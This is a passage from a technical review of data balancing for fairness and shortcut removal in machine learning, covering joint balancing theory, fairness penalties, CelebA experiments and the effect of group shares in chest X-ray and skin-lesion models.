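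- **Second factor:** The images also contain a green cross, which is on the same side in 90% of the large digits but only 20% of the small ones. The researchers balanced digit and colour but not the cross.
- **Mixed colour:** The attribute no longer sets the colour alone. The noise is blue if the digit is large or the attribute is 1, and red otherwise.

In the fourth task, a BERT classifier predicts whether readers found an Amazon clothing review helpful. Schrouff and colleagues added the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my", and this suffix is the attribute. A hidden random variable influences the suffix and flips some of the labels, so the suffix correlates with helpfulness without affecting it.

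They tested each model on data like its own training data and on data in which neither the attribute nor the cross was related to the class. The last three columns below come from the second test. The odds gap is the average of two differences between the groups, one in the model's mean output for true positives and one for true negatives.

| Task | Training | Accuracy, like training (%) | Accuracy, unrelated (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Odds gap (points) |
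|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise | Skewed | 93.7 | 71.7 | 38.0 | 53.9 |
| | Joint balance | 87.1 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 1.8 |
| Reviews | Class balance | 65.8 | 55.8 | 9.2 | 54.2 |
| | Joint balance | 57.4 | 58.3 | 39.9 | 6.0 |
| Second factor | Joint balance | 76.9 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 9.4 |
| Mixed colour | Joint balance | 90.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 55.4 |

With coloured noise, joint balancing almost eliminated the odds gap. A rule that used only the colour would be right on 92.5% of the skewed images, and the network trained on them reached 93.7%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recover the colour from each network's last hidden layer. It was right 99.6% of the time for the network trained on skewed data and 48.6% for the one trained on balanced data, which is no better than guessing.

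On the reviews, joint balancing cut the odds gap from 54.2 points to 6.0. Schrouff and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% a large loss. But the two accuracies were measured on different test data, and the class-balanced model could use the suffix in its test. On the unrelated data, the jointly balanced model was 2.5 points more accurate. Neither model performed well, so part of the small odds gap may reflect predictions that hardly vary.

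The green cross harmed accuracy more than equality. Accuracy fell by 12 points when the cross stopped being informative, while the odds gap stayed below 10. The network was probably also far from optimal, since a rule using only the cross would correctly classify 85% of the images if balancing left the stated percentages unchanged.

### A condition for success

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) had already proved, in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, that joint balancing works for one causal graph, in which class and attribute are correlated and both affect the input, but the class affects it only through a part that can be recovered from the input. Schrouff and colleagues generalise this result by asking when the best model for the jointly balanced data is also "risk-invariant", meaning that its average loss stays the same if only the link between class and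 attribute changes.

Write C for the class part and R for the rest of the input. Two requirements on the balanced data are enough:

1. Within each class, C is independent of the attribute.
2. Once C is known, R adds nothing to the prediction of the class.

The best model is then risk-invariant, and no other risk-invariant model does better on any of the datasets in which only the link differs. On a single dataset, a model that also exploits the link can still do better. An engineer who can observe all the parts, as in some tables of records, can also check the original data before balancing. There the two requirements become:

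- C is independent of A given Y.
- R is independent of Y and C together given A.

The reason is short. Under these two assumptions, the probability of an input within a cell splits into two factors:

P(C, R | Y, A) = P(C | Y) × P(R | A).

Joint balancing replaces P(Y, A) with P(Y)P(A). The distribution of the balanced data is therefore

[P(Y) × P(C | Y)] × [P(A) × P(R | A)].

The first bracket contains only the class and the class part, C, and the second contains only the attribute and the rest, R. R no longer carries any information about the class, so the best model ignores it. Within each class, C has the same distribution in every group, so the model's true and false positive rates are each equal across groups, and it satisfies equalised odds.

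Digits with coloured noise meet both requirements, because the shape depends only on the digit and the noise only on the attribute. The cross violates the second requirement, because it is related to the digit even among images with the same colour of noise. The mixed colour also violates the second requirement. The reviews violate the first.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the position of the cross depended on the digit but, within each class, was independent of the colour. The second requirement would still fail, and the best model would still use the cross. But within each class, shape and cross would both have the same distribution for red and blue images, so error rates would be equal across colours. The cross would be a problem only if its link to the digit changed. In the actual experiment, a correlation of −0.16 between cross and attribute remained after balancing,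 which could explain some of the 9.4-point gap.

These results also concern the best possible model rather than the one that training produces. Schrouff and colleagues add that a trained network must come close to the best predictions on all the relevant datasets, which balancing cannot guarantee. If the network's last hidden layer mixes shape and colour so that the final layer cannot separate them, the model may fail even though the data meet both requirements.

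### Independent overall, dependent given the input

The failure with mixed colour is one case of a more general problem. Class and attribute can be independent in the data as a whole and still be dependent among examples with the same input, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*.

Suppose that everyone who has pneumonia or smokes has a cough, and nobody else does. A balanced dataset has 100 people in each cell:

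| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, with a cough | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| No pneumonia, with a cough | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Smoking and pneumonia are independent here, but among the 300 people with a cough, every non-smoker has pneumonia and only half of the smokers do. A classifier that uses only whether someone coughs assigns a 2/3 probability of pneumonia to everyone with a cough and 0 to everyone else. It is right for 75% of the people, but it predicts pneumonia for every healthy smoker and no healthy non-smoker, so the false positive rates differ by 100 percentage points even though the data are perfectly balanced. Schrouff and colleagues work through the same case in symbols and find an average prediction of 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other.

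Giving the classifier each patient's smoking status would help here, because a non-smoker's cough always means pneumonia, although a smoker's cough would remain ambiguous.

The mixed-colour digits follow the same pattern, but the way the colour arises also changes between training and test. In training, red noise occurs only with small digits, so the network learns to associate red with small digits. In the test data, the colour depends on the attribute alone, and a quarter of the images are large digits with red noise. The network got essentially all of these wrong, which is why its worst-group accuracy is 0.0%. That figure therefore reflects the change in how the colour arises as well as the mixing. The network scored 90.3% on data like its training set, which indicates that it would have done better if the colour had arisen in the same way in both sets.

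Puli and colleagues use an example with continuous variables. The quantity to predict, y, has a standard normal distribution, and the nuisance z equals a times y plus noise with variance 0.5. The model receives two features:

- x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 1.5
- x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.5

At a = 0, y and z are independent, as after joint balancing. The best prediction is then about 0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂, or 0.70y + 0.17z plus noise. It gives more weight to the less noisy feature, so z does not cancel out. By direct calculation, this prediction does worse than one that ignores the input if a later falls below about −2.1 or rises above about 5.6. Puli and colleagues give these limits as −1 and 5, but they treat the noise in the two features as independent, although both contain the noise in z.

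The sum x₁ + x₂ avoids the problem because it equals 2y plus noise. Once the sum is known, z adds no information about y in the balanced data. Puli and colleagues prove that a model built on features with this property never does worse than a model that ignores the input, no matter how the link between class and nuisance changes.

Their training method looks for such features in two steps. The first weights each example by P(Y) / P(Y | A), which is the same as the joint-balance weight. The second trains the model to predict the class while penalising features that, together with the class, reveal the nuisance. The nuisance can be more complex than a label. For photographs they used the image border, and a separate network estimated P(Y | A) from it. If that network memorises its training images, it assigns a probability of 1 to each image's correct class. The weights then depend only on the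 class, and such weights cannot remove the link between class and nuisance. To prevent this, Puli and colleagues calculated the weights for each fifth of the data with a network trained on the other four.

They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the training birds had their usual background and 90% of the test birds had the other one. Ordinary training reached 66% accuracy on the test set and their method reached 83%. A model trained on birds that were equally likely to appear on either background reached 90%. In another experiment, 90% of the pneumonia X-rays in training came from one hospital collection and 90% of the healthy ones came from another, and the test set reversed this pattern. Their method raised accuracy from 37%, which is worse than guessing, to 61%. Most test images in both experiments belong to combinations that were rare in training, so these figures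 are close to the accuracy on those combinations.

### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

For the digits with coloured noise, joint balancing deletes the arrows that tie class to attribute and leaves the rest of the graph intact. It does not do this for the reviews. Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing does not always have this effect, although researchers sometimes describe it that way.

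Here is an invented example. A website has 400 reviews, half of them well written, and two kinds of reader. Generous readers are more likely than strict ones to vote a review helpful, but both groups see equally good reviews:

| | Generous readers | Strict readers |
|---|---|---|
| Well written, voted helpful | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Badly written, voted helpful | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Generous readers found 130 of their 200 reviews helpful, and strict readers found 70 of their 200 helpful. Joint balancing gives a weight of 1.43 to the reviews that generous readers found unhelpful and those that strict readers found helpful, and 0.77 to the rest. This makes votes independent of reader type. But 60 of the 70 reviews that generous readers found unhelpful were badly written, and 60 of the 70 that strict readers found helpful were well written. Giving these reviews extra weight lowers the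 well-written share from 50% to 42% for generous readers and raises it from 50% to 58% for strict readers.

If the website could make all readers equally generous, which would mean deleting the arrow from readers to votes, writing quality would stay unrelated to the readers. Joint balancing, by contrast, removes one dependence but creates another. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with the same structure. After balancing, a statistical test detected no dependence between class and attribute (p = 0.34) but a clear one between attribute and text (p < 0.0001).

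Joint balancing also shifts the model's estimates. A well-written review has a 75% chance of being voted helpful in the original data and a 77% chance in the balanced data. The difference is small here, but it is why joint balancing does not necessarily give the best model in a causal task.

Suppose a classifier in this example predicts "helpful" for every well-written review, regardless of its readers. It recognises 69% of the helpful reviews with generous readers (90 of 130) and 86% of those with strict readers (60 of 70). No form of balancing by class and group can change these figures for a given classifier, because it gives every review in a cell the same weight. So in a causal task, a classifier can use only the proper evidence and still violate equalised odds. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat the two kinds of reader differently.

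### Adding a fairness penalty

If joint balancing leaves a gap, an engineer may want to add a fairness penalty, a term in the loss that grows when the model's outputs differ between groups. Makar et al. and Schrouff et al. both used maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if two distributions are identical.

Makar and colleagues combined it with joint-balance weights. They trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as a possible shortcut. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent, where 50 is chance, for test data with the same link between sex and pneumonia and for test data with no link.

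| Training | Same link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71 | 62 |
| Weights only | 86 | 69 |
| Penalty only | 75 | 70 |
| Weights and penalty | 85 | 75 |

The combination did best when the link disappeared. The figures for ordinary training are imprecise, with a standard error above 6 points over five runs. They are also surprisingly low for the data with the same link, where the shortcut should have helped.

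The penalty works better with the weights because it requires the model's internal features, and so its diagnoses, to have the same distribution for both sexes. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men are ill, a perfect classifier cannot meet that requirement. Any classifier that diagnoses the same share of both sexes must have error rates for women and men that add up to at least 80%. Joint balancing makes the share of ill patients the same for both sexes, so a perfect classifier satisfies the penalty. Makar and colleagues prove that, under their graph, the weights alone are enough with unlimited data. With limited data, the weights make training noisy, and the penalty reduces that noise. On their own version of Waterbirds, the penalty helped even when bird and background were unrelated from the start.

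Schrouff and colleagues added penalties when training on already balanced data, and the effect depended on the causal graph. For the digits, the penalty was for violating equalised odds, which requires the outputs to be independent of the attribute within each class. A perfect classifier always meets that requirement, so balancing and the penalty are compatible in principle.

With coloured noise, the penalty had little effect because there was hardly any gap left to remove. With mixed colour, it helped a lot. At medium strengths, accuracy on the unrelated data came close to accuracy on the training distribution and worst-group accuracy rose markedly, so the network had evidently stopped relying on the colour.

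With the green cross, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on the unrelated data to chance level, below what joint balancing had achieved alone. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the network came to rely only on the cross, which fits the result because the cross is uninformative in that test. This does not fully explain why the network stopped using the digit's shape, which is also independent of the colour within each class. The cross may be easier to learn than the shape.

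The review experiments used a different penalty, which makes the outputs independent of the attribute overall. The graph justifies this for the original data, where the text has no connection to the suffix. On that data, at medium to high penalty strengths, the model's accuracy hardly depended on how strongly suffix and helpfulness were linked in the test data. On the jointly balanced data, medium strengths made the model less stable, and accuracy was lower than for models trained on the original data with a similar penalty. This is better evidence of harm from balancing than the comparison with class balance, because both sets of models were evaluated on the same tests.

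In the invented reviews, the harm arises because joint balancing makes well-written reviews 42% of one group and 58% of the other. A model that relies on writing quality would then predict "helpful" more often for strict readers, and the penalty would make it rely less on writing quality. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty without balancing for the reviews.

### Looking for the cause in CelebA

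Nobody knows the full causal graph of CelebA's celebrity photographs, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer from experiments why joint balancing falls short there. The task is again to recognise blond hair, with perceived sex as the attribute. They subsampled the data to 4,096 training images and tested on 400 balanced ones, mainly using VGG, an older type of image network.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Odds gap (points) |
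|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1 | 31.4 | 24.3 |
| Joint balance | 83.9 | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| Joint balance, pretrained network | 87.4 | 72.6 | 11.1 |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 |

Joint balancing more than doubled the worst-group accuracy and halved the odds gap, but a considerable gap remained. Assuming the task is anti-causal, Schrouff and colleagues considered three explanations: poor internal features, a part of the input that mixes class and attribute, or another factor tied to both.

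To test the first explanation, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which should have better features. Worst-group accuracy rose by 5 points, but the odds gap hardly changed, so they looked for another explanation. The rise is uncertain because the result without pretraining varied by about 9 points between runs, and the smallest cell of the test set has at most 100 photographs.

Next they trained on the original data with the equalised-odds penalty. If the problem were a mixed part, performance should level off at a good value as the penalty grew, as it had for the mixed-colour digits. If it were another factor, worst-group accuracy should collapse, as it had with the green cross. Worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%, so they conclude that another factor is the more likely cause.

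This conclusion is tentative because an overly strong penalty could have produced this model without any second factor. The model probably answered "not blond" for nearly everyone, which removes the odds gap and still gives a high average if most people in the test are not blond. The test cells must differ in size, because with four equal cells a model with 14.6% accuracy on its worst cell could average at most 78.7%, and the table reports 81.3%.

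A search for the factor found no obvious candidate. After balancing, blond hair's correlation with CelebA's other labels grew most for black hair, which has little to do with sex. Its correlations with bushy eyebrows, baldness and hats also changed slightly. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that several weak associations may add up, or that the factor has no label, like the children in the COCO kitchens.

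Another possible cause is the training set, which at about 4,000 images is small for a network trained from scratch. Too little data can leave errors unequal even if the graph is ideal. Larger models did not solve the problem, though. The researchers also trained four vision transformers, a newer type of image network, with 17 to 690 million parameters, and perceived sex could still be recovered from the internal features of all four after balancing.

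### Using the conditions on real data

The main obstacle in practice is that the graph is seldom known. For images and text, nobody can measure the class part, so its independence from the attribute is an assumption. Engineers can sometimes find reasons to doubt it, as in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, a paper from October 2026.

It uses the same graph as Makar and colleagues, applied to biographies. The occupation determines the description of the work, and gender affects only names and pronouns. Under that assumption, a language model can rewrite each biography to express a chosen gender at the time of use, and the training set doesn't need balancing. But De-Arteaga and colleagues could still guess gender correctly about two thirds of the time after deleting names and pronouns. If some of the remaining evidence of gender lies in how women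 and men describe the same occupation, the class part differs between the groups within a class, and the first requirement fails for both rewriting and joint balancing.

The theory also assumes that only the link between class and attribute changes between training and use. If a hospital buys new scanners or a website attracts different reviewers, the inputs within each cell change too, and the guarantee no longer applies. All four constructed tasks have two classes and two groups, and Schrouff and colleagues expect more classes or groups to bring further complications, especially in estimation. They mostly balanced by subsampling and warn that reweighting may give more variable results.

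They advise against balancing by default. An engineer who suspects a second factor can try balancing that too, as M4 does with its list of proxies. They recommend the equalised-odds penalty for a mixed part, and the overall penalty on the original data for a causal task. Choosing between these remedies requires at least a rough idea of the graph, and the CelebA experiments illustrate how hard that is to get from the model's errors alone.

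## Chest X-rays and skin images: group shares that barely affect accuracy

Most advice on balancing medical imaging data has been about group totals, such as including about as many women as men in a training set. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) provided influential evidence for this advice. Later experiments found that a group's share often matters less than this study suggests, and that its effect depends on how differently a model represents the groups.

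### Five mixes of women and men

Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which 56.5% were of men. They varied only the share of women in the training data (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and kept the total fixed. Men and women had the same number of images of each disease, so sex gave no information about disease in the mixed sets.

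The performance measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Networks trained only on men consistently did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the same was true with the sexes swapped. When a sex made up a quarter of the training data, its average AUC was significantly lower than with equal numbers of men and women. But raising its share from half to 100% brought no significant gain. The pattern recurred with three network designs and in CheXpert, a second X-ray collection.

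The researchers concluded that diverse data help both sexes, and they urged regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to include sex in their guidelines for diagnostic software. However, a statistically significant difference can be small. The 20 random splits used for each comparison also share many images, so a test that treats them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

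### When more images of women do not help women

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections. Some NIH patients have up to 184 X-rays, so a few people can dominate training. To prevent this, they kept one image per patient. They preferred images with a disease label because the software that labels images from radiologists' reports can misclassify "no change from previous" as "no finding". They trained on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, again with a fixed total.

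The share of women in the training data strongly affected results for some diseases, but it did not explain all the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the NIH models did better on men at every mix of men and women, even when trained only on women. In CheXpert the pattern was reversed.

*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) explains that breast tissue, one suspected cause, can shadow the lower lungs and make the task harder. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. An anatomical cause should also favour the same sex in both collections. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, large pneumothorax gaps appeared only in the NIH test images, whichever collection they trained on.

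Chest drains are a better explanation. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so a drain is a strong clue to the diagnosis. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models did worse on patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain, or a drain but no pneumothorax. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that men and women differed in how often they had drains and heart-monitor wires, and that balancing these in the test data made performance equal for both sexes.

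An invented example shows why balancing sex would not help. The training set has 100 patients in each combination of sex and disease:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, with a drain | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| No pneumothorax, with a drain | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

A classifier that relies only on drains has a true positive rate of 60% for men and 40% for women, and an AUC of 75% and 65% respectively. Adding more women with the same pattern of drains changes none of these figures. The drain has the same role as the unlabelled child in the COCO kitchens. It is also a poor clue in practice, because a patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already.

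A model can even work better for one group when it is trained on another group's images. In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs in abdominal CT scans of only men or only women. They scored each outline by how much it overlapped with an expert's. The table gives the percentage change in that score when the model was trained on the opposite sex to the test patients instead of the same sex, so a positive number means that training on the opposite sex worked better.

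| Organ | Women, TotalSegmentator | Men, TotalSegmentator | Women, AMOS | Men, AMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kidney | 3.57 | −5.94 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Left kidney | 2.45 | −6.17 | 1.25 | −0.42 |
| Liver | 1.61 | −0.67 | −2.63 | −0.23 |
| Pancreas | 4.15 | −2.79 | 1.40 | −1.64 |

In seven of the eight comparisons on two public scan collections, TotalSegmentator and AMOS, models trained on men outlined women's organs better than models trained on women did. Several of these differences could be chance, but the one for left kidneys in AMOS was significant. Čevora and colleagues suggest that this happened because the men's scans were more varied. In TotalSegmentator, the standard deviation of kidney volume was 80 mL for men and 69 mL for women. The researchers matched the groups as closely as they could on scanner and site but acknowledge that other differences may remain.

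The largest group does not always get the best results either. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tested several vision-language assistants on MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection of chest X-rays. Results were almost always best for Black patients and never best for White patients, although White patients were the largest group and outnumbered Black patients by more than two to one.

### Skin lesions and the share of men

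The mix of sexes can matter more in skin images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on seven mixes of men and women to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Within each sex, half the lesions were malignant and half the patients were under 60. The training sets all had about 3,500 images, so almost nothing varied except the share of each sex.

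The ordinary model did better on men when men made up 75%, 95% or 100% of the training images. It did about equally well on both sexes when the images were split equally, and also when 75% or 95% were of women, although at 95% only about 180 images were of men. It did better on women only when all the training images were of women.

Balancing age did not have the same effect. Raumanns and colleagues compared training sets with mostly young patients, an even mix and mostly old patients, and results were best for the youngest patients with all three. The study is exploratory, with five runs per mix and no significance tests.

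### Eleven mixes for each attribute

An engineer cannot predict from these results which groups need a larger share. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to do so in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, since retitled *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. They first trained a model on a random sample of the data, then continued training on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They repeated this for many attributes in three real datasets: MIMIC-CXR, where the task is to detect fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion); HAM10000, a set of skin lesions; and CivilComments.

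Alloula and colleagues retrained either the whole network or only its last layer. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy (the average of its true positive and true negative rates) against that group's share of the training data, then averaged the two slopes. The table gives this average as the gain, in percentage points, when a group's share rises from 0% to 100%.

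| Dataset | Attribute | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| | Race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin lesions | Source of image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| | Place on body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
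| | Mentions race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| | Mentions gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |

These differences compare training data with none of a group to training data with only that group. If the line fits, raising a sex's share from 20% to 50% would gain it 0.1 points on the X-rays and 1.7 on the skin lesions. The share of each sex or race barely matters on the X-rays, but the share matters more on the skin lesions when the whole network can change. This fits the gaps that Raumanns and colleagues found.

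Alloula and colleagues then tested three common explanations for why a group might benefit from a larger share: it was scarce in the first round of training, the first model performed poorly on it, or its classes were very uneven. None of these predicted the slopes consistently, although some correlations were statistically significant. Some groups with less than a fifth of the original data gained nothing from a larger share.

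### Separation inside the model

The distance between groups in the model's internal features was a better predictor. In one example, a network sorts red and green handwritten digits into even and odd. Once it has learned the shapes, it can classify green digits after further training on red ones alone, but training only on digits below 5 does little to help it recognise a 7. The groups split by digit were about twice as far apart in the network's features as those split by colour, and only the groups split by digit lost accuracy as their share fell. Scarcity and poor initial accuracy cannot explain this difference, because the groups started with equal shares and equal accuracy.

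The measure of distance is total variation: half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a model sorts patients with a disease into three patterns:

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The distance is (10 + 0 + 10)/2 = 10 points. For any classifier that uses only these patterns, the true positive rates for women and men differ by at most 10 points. So if the distance is small within each class, any violation of equalised odds is also small, whatever the training data. If the distance is large, error rates can differ between the groups but don't have to.

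Comparing patients within the same class is essential because, if one group is ill more often, the groups' average features will differ even when illness looks the same in both.

Across attributes, this distance correlated significantly with sensitivity to a group's share in all three real datasets. The correlation also held when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained models from scratch. One exception is skin lesion location. Lesions on the trunk and on the limbs were about as close in the model's features as two random groups, yet the slope was 8.2 points when the whole network was retrained.

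Alloula and colleagues also penalised the distance during the first round of training, for five attributes of the X-rays. The distance fell by 13%, and the average change in accuracy with a group's share fell from 1 point to zero. This supports a causal link between the two, but overall accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%, a large loss for removing such a small effect.

### A limit on what group totals can change

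The theorem behind this explanation compares two models that share the same features but have different last layers, trained on sets with different group shares. Write Acc′ and Acc″ for their overall balanced accuracies, and Acc′(a) and Acc″(a) for their balanced accuracies on group a. If the total variation distance between the groups, averaged over the classes, is at most ε in the test data, then

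|Acc′(a) − Acc″(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|.

An earlier version had 4ε in place of 2ε. The proof uses the fact that, within each class, the distribution for all patients is a mixture of the groups' distributions, so each group's distribution lies within ε of the mixture. Either model's accuracy on a group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so Acc′(a) and Acc″(a) differ by at most 2ε plus the difference between Acc′ and Acc″.

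Alloula and colleagues assume that the training sets differ only in the groups' shares, while the proportion of positives stays fixed both overall and within each group. This is a strong condition. If one group has share α and base rate b₁, and the other has base rate b₀, the overall proportion of positives is

αb₁ + (1 − α)b₀.

It can stay fixed as α changes only if b₁ = b₀. Class and group are then independent in every mixed training set, so the theorem covers only changes in group totals and does not imply that an engineer can ignore skewed cells like those in the tweets. The inequality would hold for any two last layers on the same features, but skewed cells can greatly lower overall accuracy, which makes the last term large.

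The experiments relax one part of the assumption by letting the overall proportion of positives change. Random sampling within groups keeps each group's base rate fixed, but the overall proportion stayed roughly constant for only 10 of the 25 attributes. Pleural effusion appears in 35% of the X-rays from portable scanners and 11% of those from fixed ones, so raising the share of portable scans from 0% to 100% triples the share of positives. This increase may account for part of the effect. In the skin data, malignant lesions are twice as common in one sex as in the other.

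The limit is also loose. It allowed changes of up to 25 points for most attributes and more than 50 for the skin lesions, but the slopes for the last layer never exceeded 2 points. The researchers also only approximated the quantity in the theorem, by averaging the distances for each feature. This misses differences in how features combine, which can lower the estimate, while small samples inflate it. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the explanation than the numerical limits.

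### Choosing what to balance for a foundation model

A hospital might use this result to decide which images to collect. Alloula and colleagues tried it with two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, which other developers had trained on more than a million images each. They left the models unchanged and trained a single classification layer on the features these produced for MIMIC X-rays.

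In both models, groups that differed in X-ray view were furthest apart, followed by those that differed in age, then sex and ethnicity. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing the X-ray view would help most, and it did. Training on equal numbers of both views, rather than on one view alone, raised average accuracy by more than 2 points with CheXagent and more than 3 with RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing sex or race had little effect.

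The ranking is more useful than the size of the gain, because few hospitals would train on a single view, and a hospital that already has both views would gain less. Distance correlated strongly with sensitivity for both models (0.60 to 0.95).

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

Most of these studies measure AUC or balanced accuracy, and both can hide unequal errors. Suppose that scores for healthy and sick patients in one group follow N(−1,1) and N(1,1), and that every score in a second group is 0.5 higher. The AUC is 92% in both groups, because the shift does not change the order of patients within a group. With a shared cut-off at 0, the error rates differ:

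| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 84% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 31% |

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, evaluated 117 chest X-ray models. They compared patients within the same hospital, because an apparent race difference in pooled data can be a difference between hospitals. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a significant race difference in AUC. However, false positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

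The researchers then tested 299 more models, most of them built on image encoders they had pretrained themselves. Some of these encoders had been trained on equal numbers of X-rays from patients of each race, but the pattern was the same. This is direct evidence that balancing groups can leave error rates unequal, at least when only the encoder's training data is balanced.

Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They did not test joint balancing of the data for the final classifier. Testing it would be useful because unequal base rates shift a model's scores whenever the model can infer the group from the image, as with the tweets.

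### Balancing by the cause of the gap

The chest drains suggest another approach, which is to balance the feature that causes the gap instead of the group that suffers from it. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* tests this on four datasets with artificial links between variables. In the version with chest X-rays, the class is pleural effusion, the shortcut is a pacemaker, and the third variable is sex. Both sexes are equally common and equally often ill. But illness and pacemaker agree, meaning that a patient has both or neither, for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other:

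| | First sex | Second sex |
|---|---|---|
| Illness and pacemaker agree | 47.5% | 40% |
| They disagree | 2.5% | 10% |

In the test data, all eight combinations of illness, pacemaker and sex are equally common. The next table gives the lower of the two sexes' accuracies and the gap between them, or the equivalent for the other datasets. The figures are averages over two methods, resampling and group DRO.

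| Groups used for balancing | Lowest accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Sex | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Sex and illness | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Pacemaker and illness | 77.9 | 3.2 |
| All three | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |

Of the methods that did not use all three variables, balancing the combinations of pacemaker and illness narrowed the gap between the sexes most, even though it ignores sex. The sexes are already equal in size, and so are the four combinations of sex and illness, so resampling by either leaves the data unchanged on average. By contrast, balancing pacemaker and illness raises the share of patients who have one without the other from 12.5% to 50%.

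That still leaves some of the shortcut within each sex. After balancing, illness and pacemaker status match for 73% of the first sex and 36% of the second, and these opposite links cancel out only when the sexes are combined. Balancing all eight combinations removes the link within each sex, which would explain the slightly better result.

Alloula and colleagues also tried two methods that change the model instead of the weights. Across all four methods, correcting for sex or its equivalent harmed overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, and correcting for random groups did about as badly. Balancing sex could not make these data more skewed, so the harm probably comes from the methods themselves. The fall in the table is small compared with the variation between runs, so the evidence that balancing by sex doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

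Balancing on a known shortcut does not require perfect labels for it. Performance declined once more than a tenth of the labels for the balancing groups were wrong, but it stayed above that of ordinary training. Finding the shortcut is harder, and these experiments assume it is already known. A gap between the sexes is a reason to look for drains, wires or differences in scanners, but it does not show which groups to balance.

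*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of bias: a disease can be more common in one group, look different in it, or be labelled by a different standard. Joint balancing corrects only for differences in how common the disease is.

### Small effects and missing patients

The flat slopes do not justify leaving smaller groups out of data collection. In the chest X-ray experiments, even models trained on a set with 0% women had already been through a first round of training on about 33,000 X-rays, roughly half of them of women. When *Representation Invariance and Allocation* trained models from scratch, the effects on the loss were about ten times as large as when only the last layer changed. The earlier networks of Larrazabal and colleagues were first trained on ordinary photographs,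 so a set without women meant that no women were included in any of the medical training. This may be one reason why the sex mix had a clearer effect in that study.

Broad categories can also hide an effect. The X-ray experiments compared white patients with everyone else, and Alloula and colleagues warn that a flat slope for these two groups does not mean ethnicity is irrelevant. If accuracy fell by 10 points for people who make up 5% of the second group, the group's average would fall by only half a point.

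The main reason Ceccon and colleagues gave for collecting more data was reliable testing, which matters here too. The skin test set has 1,000 images, but for one sex, only about 50 show malignant lesions.

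## Face recognition: balanced training sets and unequal error rates

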